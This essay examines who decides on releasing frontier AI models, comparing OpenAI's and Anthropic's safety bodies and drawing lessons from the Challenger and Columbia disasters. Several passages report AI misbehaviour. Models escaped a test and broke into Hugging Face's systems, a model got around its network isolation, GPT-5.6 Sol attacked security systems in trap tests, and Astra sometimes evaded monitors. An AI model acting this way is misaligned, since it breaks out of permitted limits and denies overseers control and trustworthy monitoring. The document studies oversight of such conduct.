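# Safety officers and release boards at frontier AI companies

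## How a frontier model comes to be released, and who takes part in the decision

A safety officer is a named person inside an AI company who judges whether a new model is safe enough to move to its next stage. A release board is a standing committee that makes the same judgment. Some release boards must approve a model before it moves on, while others can only object. Many companies also have a board safety committee, a group of company or foundation directors who oversee safety decisions.

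*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. Developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will have, so somebody has to examine each new model and decide what to do with it. A company can release the model without restriction, release it with safeguards, or withhold it.

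Leading AI companies have set out in advance how they intend to decide whether to release a model, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks and found that they include conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's protections fall short.

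The conditions usually depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stricter rules begin. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

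Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs to justify continuing. It can do so with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

### One model's path to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example because the company wrote about it at almost every step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two months after the launch, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In practice there are five stages, because research covers both training and testing, and external deployment often starts with a small group of customers.

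A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of it, and then practises tasks for reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The company must decide whether to start a training run, and afterwards whether to continue, modify or pause it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff track how often automated monitors flag misbehaviour during the run, and use this as one input to that choice.

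In July 2026, while Astra was in development, other OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered some of Astra's training. A larger run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Nobody outside the company could use these models yet, so a body that reviewed only public launches would have had no part in the decision to pause training.

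Fairly junior people can also stop work at this stage, though interrupting a job for an afternoon is a much smaller step than refusing a launch. Under the monitoring arrangements OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that by November the company had a "control room" that could cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

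Testing overlaps with training. In early August, Astra did well enough in OpenAI's evaluations that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, but the company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser's protections, and on 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

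Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that the company wrote largely to satisfy Californian and European law, a benchmark result can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot prove that it has. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and people with different stakes in the launch may well make it differently.

In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. This raises the risk, since a model that was isolated during training may now reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and the company's code and infrastructure. For a long time, this stage drew less outside attention than public release. For Astra, OpenAI added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, which it had to pass before staff could use it. The company disclosed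 this on launch day in its *Safety overview* (2026).

At the limited-release stage, the company decides who gets which abilities. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a restricted set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A smaller group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions. A few days is little time to learn from early users, so for most of Astra's abilities the limited and general releases were nearly one decision.

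The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. OpenAI had built traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Releasing Astra therefore meant accepting a model that misbehaved less in tests but might be harder to catch if it did misbehave. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was acceptable, so it matters who takes part in the decision.

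### Who signs off

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement has three tiers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees those decisions. In the terms used above, the advisory group is a release board with the power to recommend, and the committee is a board safety committee.

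It is harder to tell how this worked for Astra. In its four posts about the model in August and September, OpenAI wrote that "we" had concluded, paused, restarted and released, but did not say which body had done so or whether anybody had argued for a longer delay. In its November account of its process, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open whether all of them must be.

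OpenAI says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more time to meet its safety standards. The company has also moved towards asking for written grounds earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as something it was still working towards.

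### The three lines model

Older industries have a standard way of dividing this kind of work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promotes what it calls the Three Lines Model, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) reports that most listed companies have adopted it, financial firms especially. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to a company that provides AI:

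- The first line is the department that develops and operates the system.
- The second line is the risk management department, which acts as a check on the developers.
- The third line is internal audit, which independently verifies the work of both.

A chief risk officer reports to the directors on how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far they can trust those reports. Directors who hear only from the risk officer have no good way of knowing whether the tests were sound or whether anyone followed the procedure, so the auditors stay independent of management and report straight to the board.

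A safety officer belongs in the risk management line. A release board mostly does too, but if it includes the heads of research or product, some of its members are reviewing their own work. A safety committee of the board of directors sits above all three lines and depends on the information they report to it.

AI companies have tended to be weakest in audit. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) observed that most big technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected the risks of AI to society, and urged research labs to set up an audit function. Outsiders can do some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors from four organisations. These are outside evaluators who have working access inside the company for a period. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks concern the models' behaviour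 and the quality of OpenAI's tests and monitors. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four had the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is central to an auditor's work in the three lines model.

### What weighs against a delay

The most obvious cost of holding a model back is lost revenue. Training and running these models takes vast amounts of expensive computing, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that commercial pressure may tempt companies to cut corners on safety. Safeguards also cost money, even when they don't delay a release. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models.

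Investors add to the pressure. Schuett and colleagues describe "mission drift", in which a company gradually puts more weight on profit as it keeps raising money from people who care more about it. Some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have adopted a legal form meant to resist this, the public benefit corporation. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which directors must balance against the shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors legal room to accept an expensive delay, but the form sets no rule for when they must.

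Staff also have a financial interest in a release. Technology companies commonly pay employees partly in shares or options, so a successful launch can make the people who worked on it richer, as well as any safety officer who holds equity.

Competition also affects release decisions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, an episode that Schuett and colleagues cite. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to comparable standards. This is probably true, although saying so serves OpenAI's interests while it is proposing common rules for everybody.

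The last interest is peculiar to this industry, because a new model can help build the next one. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly. A company that keeps a strong model from its own researchers therefore loses working time from the first day, well before it loses any customers. Blocking internal deployment may thus meet more resistance than blocking a launch, though fewer people outside the company would hear of it.

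### The central problem

The company that gains from a release also creates the body that may stop it, pays that body's members and can replace them. It can reorganise a safety team as it would any other department. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI also writes the rules. Its safety staff, lawyers and executives can all propose changes to its governance framework, and material changes go to the directors' committee "for oversight", a weaker term than "approval".

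A company may still choose to hold back, since a serious accident would hurt it too. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but OpenAI halted its training in the summer. It halted training again, for 11 days, after a model got around its network isolation on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* dates the end of that pause to 1 October. The pauses do not show whether a safety body could have forced them on executives who wanted to carry on, because OpenAI presented them as the company's own choices.

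An organisation chart reveals little about how much influence a release board has. The board's approval may be required before anything proceeds, or it may only give advice that the chief executive can ignore. It may review every large training run or only the finished product. Much also depends on who sits on the board, who can remove them, and who runs the tests and reports the results. It also matters what happens to the career and shares of a person who says no, and whether executives would believe that person's threat to halt a launch.

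## The bodies now in place at the main companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a committee of directors from the nonprofit that controls the company can stop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer decide together, and the directors usually learn of the decision afterwards. Each company wrote its own rules, but OpenAI also made promises about its committee to two state governments, which gives those promises some legal weight.

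### OpenAI's advisers and executives

The Safety Advisory Group works mainly from two documents. Staff first run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, before deciding. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that would remain after release.

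The group then has three choices under the Preparedness Framework. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The framework does not include the option of advising against a release, though demanding safeguards that nobody can yet build would have much the same effect.

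Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI writes that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". A launch therefore doesn't need the group's approval, and the group can't veto or delay it.

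Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, so the chair could presumably advance a recommendation over most members' objections. The group does have the final say on whether the framework applies to a model in unclear cases, which matters because a model outside the framework skips the whole process.

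OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the company's vice president for research and safety, after the department's head, Johannes Heidecke, left in the summer of 2026, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the reorganisation would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may be right, but the head of safety now answers to someone who is also responsible for research, so the second line of defence reports to a person who also has first-line duties.

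OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the test results and its reasons for deploying the model, subject to redaction, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a launch announcement whether the chief executive followed the group's advice or overruled it.

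These rules date from April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 the company was still preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 update. So OpenAI seems to have crossed its highest threshold under rules it had meant to revise first.

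European law adds another body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. This subsidiary is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board oversees the risks from those models for EU purposes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not specify whether the board could stop a European release. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployment.

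### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board safety committee took its present form in September 2024. It had just finished a 90-day review of the company's safety practices and had recommended, among other changes, that it become independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

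At that point it was unclear how much the committee could do by itself. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee "along with the full board" would oversee launches and could delay one until safety concerns were addressed. The Preparedness Framework of the following April is vaguer. Under it, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, but "the Board" may reverse a decision. This suggests that the committee needed the other directors' support to stop a launch.

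OpenAI gave a stronger account of the committee's powers in October 2025, when it needed the cooperation of California and Delaware to restructure. It had started as a nonprofit, with its business in a for-profit subsidiary, and wanted a structure that would let it raise money more easily. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, pressed it, OpenAI proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would continue to control. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

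In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the company's restructuring, relying on a list of commitments from OpenAI. Four of the clauses concern decisions about safety.

Clause 8 allows directors of the corporation to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. This departs significantly from the balancing of interests usually required of a public benefit corporation's directors. The restriction is in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and also applies when directors deal with actions of the safety committee.

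The clause still leaves directors a lot of discretion. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a useful model serves humanity better than holding it back. The clause forbids releasing a model for the sake of the share price, but a director who wanted to release it could usually give another reason. The restriction also doesn't cover ordinary business decisions, so someone has to decide that a question is about safety before it applies.

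Clause 9 keeps the committee within the Foundation. In it, the Foundation and the corporation promise to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a veto, because no such action should proceed until the committee agrees. The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was. OpenAI must send the contract, which is not public, and any material amendments to the attorney general.

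Clause 10 requires the chair to be a director of the Foundation and bars him from being a director of the corporation. Kolter therefore has no vote at the company whose products he oversees and does not owe its shareholders a director's duties. He can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, and anything else it shares with the board about safety. The clause gives these rights only to the chair, and it does not help him find information that executives withhold from the corporation's directors.

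The committee's most striking power is in clause 11, which lets it require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore stop a release over a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds, and an executive cannot answer its objection merely by showing that the model passed every test in the framework. The clause mentions release but not training or internal deployment. Clause 9 may fill part of this gap, because it gives the committee a general remit over both development and deployment.

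OpenAI and the attorney general can end the memorandum only by written agreement, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes about it. Clause 11 provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, but the clause also requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to that authority, which suggests that the Foundation may make such changes. The Foundation does not need the state's consent for them, and the clause sets no minimum period of notice. For certain other changes, such as a sale of control or a new mission for the corporation, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice.

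Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, announced parallel commitments a day later. Its attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) matches California's list on the main points: directors may consider only the mission in safety matters, the committee stays with the Foundation, its chair stays off the corporation's board, and the committee can halt a release even if the thresholds would permit it. The department calls the committee "a critical decision maker". However, its list omits the committee's strongest power, a contractual right of approval. The only public source for that right is one sentence in California's memorandum.

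Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had, and described one of them as the ability to request delays until the company has certain safeguards in place. A request is weaker than the requirement in clause 11, although he may have been speaking loosely. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, which carried the interview.

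Paul Christiano, who has a background in the field, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He had worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Like Kolter, he attends the corporation's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

### Anthropic's officer, directors and trust

Anthropic's process centres on the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who carries out the company's frontier safety framework. The latest version of the framework took effect on 8 July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its rules. The officer also interprets the policy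 where it is unclear, which probably includes judging which decisions are "relevant" enough to need the officer's approval.

The main document in Anthropic's process is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Company experts draft it and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft and the criticisms, and together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

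On a plain reading, both the chief executive and the officer have to approve, so the officer could block a report that the chief executive wanted to sign. OpenAI's advisory group has no such power. Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints or can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the second signature is a much weaker check.

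Anthropic's directors normally become involved after the decision. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report, they promptly send it, along with the internal criticisms, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect company directors. Without these criticisms, directors would have little idea of what the company's own experts doubted.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for decisions that rely on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This seems sensible, because almost any release becomes easier to defend if a rival has already released something similar, and executives competing with that rival are not the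 best judges of the argument. But the executives write the first draft of the reasoning, so they have a lot of influence over whether marginal risk appears to play a "major role".

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then arrange. The Trust approves the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers see nearly everything in the report and can publish their disagreements, as long as they protect confidential information.

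Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a full external review only if the report covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress in the field. Anthropic has said it will "work toward" external review until then.

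Even a full review may come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have ordinarily approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

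Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model in the meantime. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. The policy sets out the sequence of drafting, criticism and joint approval for Risk Reports only. For a launch between two reports, the safeguard is the officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions.

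Anthropic tells its staff more than it tells the public. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions, and everyone with ordinary clearance sees a lightly redacted version. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board. Directors receive a quarterly update on these complaints. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has been given similar audit work.

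The two companies also change their rules differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, although the board may reverse the decision. Requiring a board vote is stricter, but Anthropic's policy has still changed often. The company rewrote it in February 2026, replacing its earlier pledge to pause with narrower commitments that depend on its competitors, and revised it four more times by July. Some revisions strengthened oversight, such as the one in April that gave the Trust new powers. The July version let fewer employees see an unredacted report, which had been open to everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

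### The two companies compared

| Body | Members | Formal power | Who can override it | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders whom the chief executive or a designee appoints for one year | Recommends safeguards and deployment | Leadership, which can also act without it | No promise to publish its recommendations |
| OpenAI: leadership | The chief executive or a designee | Makes the final decision to deploy | The Safety and Security Committee, or the Foundation's board | Test results and reasons for major launches, with redactions |
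| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors, with Zico Kolter as chair | Approval right by contract; can halt a release | Nobody named; the Foundation's board grants its authority | Neither its proceedings nor the contract |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive and one designated member of staff | Approve Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them | Nobody named; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major reason | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
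| Anthropic: board | The company's directors | Approves policy changes, and reports that rely on marginal risk | For those reports, the Trust can withhold its own approval | Each new policy, with a list of changes |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees | Approves reports that rely on marginal risk; can request external review and approves reviewers | For those reports, the board can withhold its own approval | Reviewers' comments, unless the review is private |

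On paper, OpenAI has the stronger body at board level and Anthropic has the stronger one within management. OpenAI's committee can halt a release for any safety reason, whereas Anthropic's policy gives its directors a say before a decision only in particular circumstances. Any company's directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, but that is a drastic step, and they would have to know there was a problem. Within management, Anthropic's officer signs the decision alongside the chief executive, while OpenAI's advisers can only try to persuade theirs. I expect the difference within management to matter more from week to week, because most decisions never reach a board.

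### Other developers

The other large developers have tended to leave the decision with executives or internal councils. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to approve a recommendation to deploy. Amazon's framework from the same month gives senior leaders a similar role, and Meta's refers to review by senior decision-makers. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI instead made individual employees the "risk owners" for particular dangers. This makes someone responsible for each danger but does not in itself give that person power over a launch.

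Google DeepMind came closest to having a release board. Under its February 2025 framework, when a model reached an early-warning threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. Members of such a council still work for the company. Anthropic has revised its own framework often, so all five frameworks may have changed since 2025.

METR lists accountability as a common element of frontier safety policies, meaning that companies intend to have some internal and external oversight of whether they follow their policies. It also stresses that each policy is distinct. A promise of oversight may refer to a committee that can stop a launch at one company and a report to senior management at another.

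### Outside assessments and unpublished terms

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, had a mixed view of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its researchers welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They thought that whether the rewrite did good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its rivals reacted.

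The complaint about self-reporting is weaker now because, two months later, the Trust gained the power to request external reviews. It still partly holds, since Anthropic's staff write the reports, its executives approve them, and the Trust has to choose to request a review.

OpenAI's arrangements are harder for an outsider to assess because the most important document, the contract behind the committee's approval right, is unavailable. The contract should settle several practical questions. It may define which actions "relate to safety and security" and whether starting a large training run is one of them. It may also specify whether the committee has to approve each model separately, whether the company can proceed if the committee misses a deadline, and what happens if the company proceeds without approval. Depending on the answers, the committee may have to approve every major step in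 advance, or it may only be able to intervene after something has alarmed it.

The Preparedness Framework does not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and Kolter treats his committee's proceedings as confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a discussion of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. It is harder to see why all of a contract that divides decisions between a charity and the company it controls would need to be secret.

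## What the power to stop a release consists of

If a company needs a committee's approval before every launch, the committee can hold up a launch by doing nothing. If launches go ahead unless the committee intervenes, its members have to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and object before launch day. People call both arrangements a power to stop a release, and often use the same phrase for weaker ones.

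### Five kinds of authority

Advice is an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore without giving a reason. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, a Manhattan Project body that advised the US president on nuclear energy. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the physicists were not full members and could not bind the committee.

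A recommendation is a formal proposal about a particular decision, and the decision-maker has to answer it. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, makes recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. The department must also give the board access to the plants. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without waiting for one, so the group is sometimes closer to an adviser.

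An approval right means that nothing proceeds until the body holding it says yes. A commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, for example, cannot operate until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses it. OpenAI's board safety committee also has an approval right, but the company has not published its terms.

A veto is a power to stop something that would otherwise proceed. For example, the US president can veto a bill, but if the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law.

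Finally, a body may have the power to set conditions for a release, such as requiring the company to first restrict a dangerous function to customers it has checked. Reviewers who can only approve or refuse a release will probably approve many that trouble them, because refusal is such a drastic step.

| Power | If the body does nothing | If the body objects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The release goes ahead | The decision-maker may ignore it |
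| Recommendation | The release usually goes ahead | The decision-maker must respond but may proceed |
| Approval right | The release waits | The release waits |
| Veto | The release goes ahead | The release stops |
| Power to impose conditions | The release goes ahead unchanged | The release waits until the company meets the conditions |

Someone higher up may be able to override any of these. Their legal force also varies. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding on the company. An outside board can bind the company by contract but cannot force it to obey. The worst legal consequence of ignoring the board would be liability for breach of contract, which a company might accept for the sake of a very profitable launch.

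### What happens when nobody decides

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Friday, and its safety committee receives hundreds of pages of test results on Wednesday night. One result looks odd. If the committee has an approval right, its members can spend the next week investigating while the launch waits, but if it has a veto, they have until Friday to decide whether to block the launch on a suspicion, which most people would find much harder than continuing to investigate.

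The default also affects executives' incentive to cooperate. An executive who needs approval for a release will want to send the evidence early and answer questions quickly. If the release goes ahead unless the safety officer or board blocks it, the executive may do better by sending the evidence late.

Small procedural rules can change which power a board has in practice. If the company may launch whenever the board hasn't replied within five days, the board's approval right becomes a veto with a five-day deadline. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority or too high a quorum could bias a board towards inaction. A board that cannot reach a decision blocks the release if it holds an approval right, but allows it if it holds only a veto. They also warn that a board would respond badly to an emergency if it could meet at short notice only at the company's request. This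 matters most for a veto, since the members need to meet before they can use it.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, the activity stops by default unless staff can rule out a breach, but a launch can go ahead if the advisory group says nothing.

### The Challenger launch

An approval right protects people only if its holders demand good evidence before they approve. NASA's launch procedure in 1986 was a chain of approvals. Contractors certified in writing that their parts of the space shuttle were ready, and the review then moved up through three levels of NASA management. By mid-January, contractors had certified every part of the shuttle Challenger.

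On 27 January, the day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall below freezing overnight. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Cold hardens the rubber, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On earlier flights, the coldest seals had been at about 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

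That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told NASA in a teleconference that the company recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, which gave Thiokol a veto in practice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to withdraw Thiokol's objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

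Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, in a colleague's summary of the meeting, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch. Lund also testified that the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening, without his noticing the change, his team was trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work. They were unable to prove it.

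It is hard to see how anyone could have proved beforehand that the Challenger launch would fail. Boisjoly had no figures for the effect of the cold, and somebody on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that five of the seals had not failed, so an engineer who had "proved" that all of them would fail would have been wrong. A one-in-ten chance of killing the crew would be far too high, but such a launch would probably succeed, so nobody could prove in advance that it would fail.

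Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure the managers were under. Boisjoly thought it was a lot, while Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Mason and Lund both remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. All three may have been right, because the change in the burden of proof could have produced the same decision without anyone raising their voice.

The formal approvals had already failed by then. In July 1985, after damage to a seal, NASA imposed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived it six times in a row. Officials at the top two levels of the review did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness paperwork for Challenger was several inches thick but did not mention the problem.

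### Columbia and the power to waive the rules

NASA made a similar mistake 17 years later. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit so they could assess the damage, and managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers then had to prove that there was a safety problem without the pictures they needed to do so. The report says NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". Columbia broke up on its way home, and its crew of seven died.

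NASA created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but its head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" needed to certify a flight, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two, so that the safety body could stop any launch. The Columbia board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down preparations for a flight.

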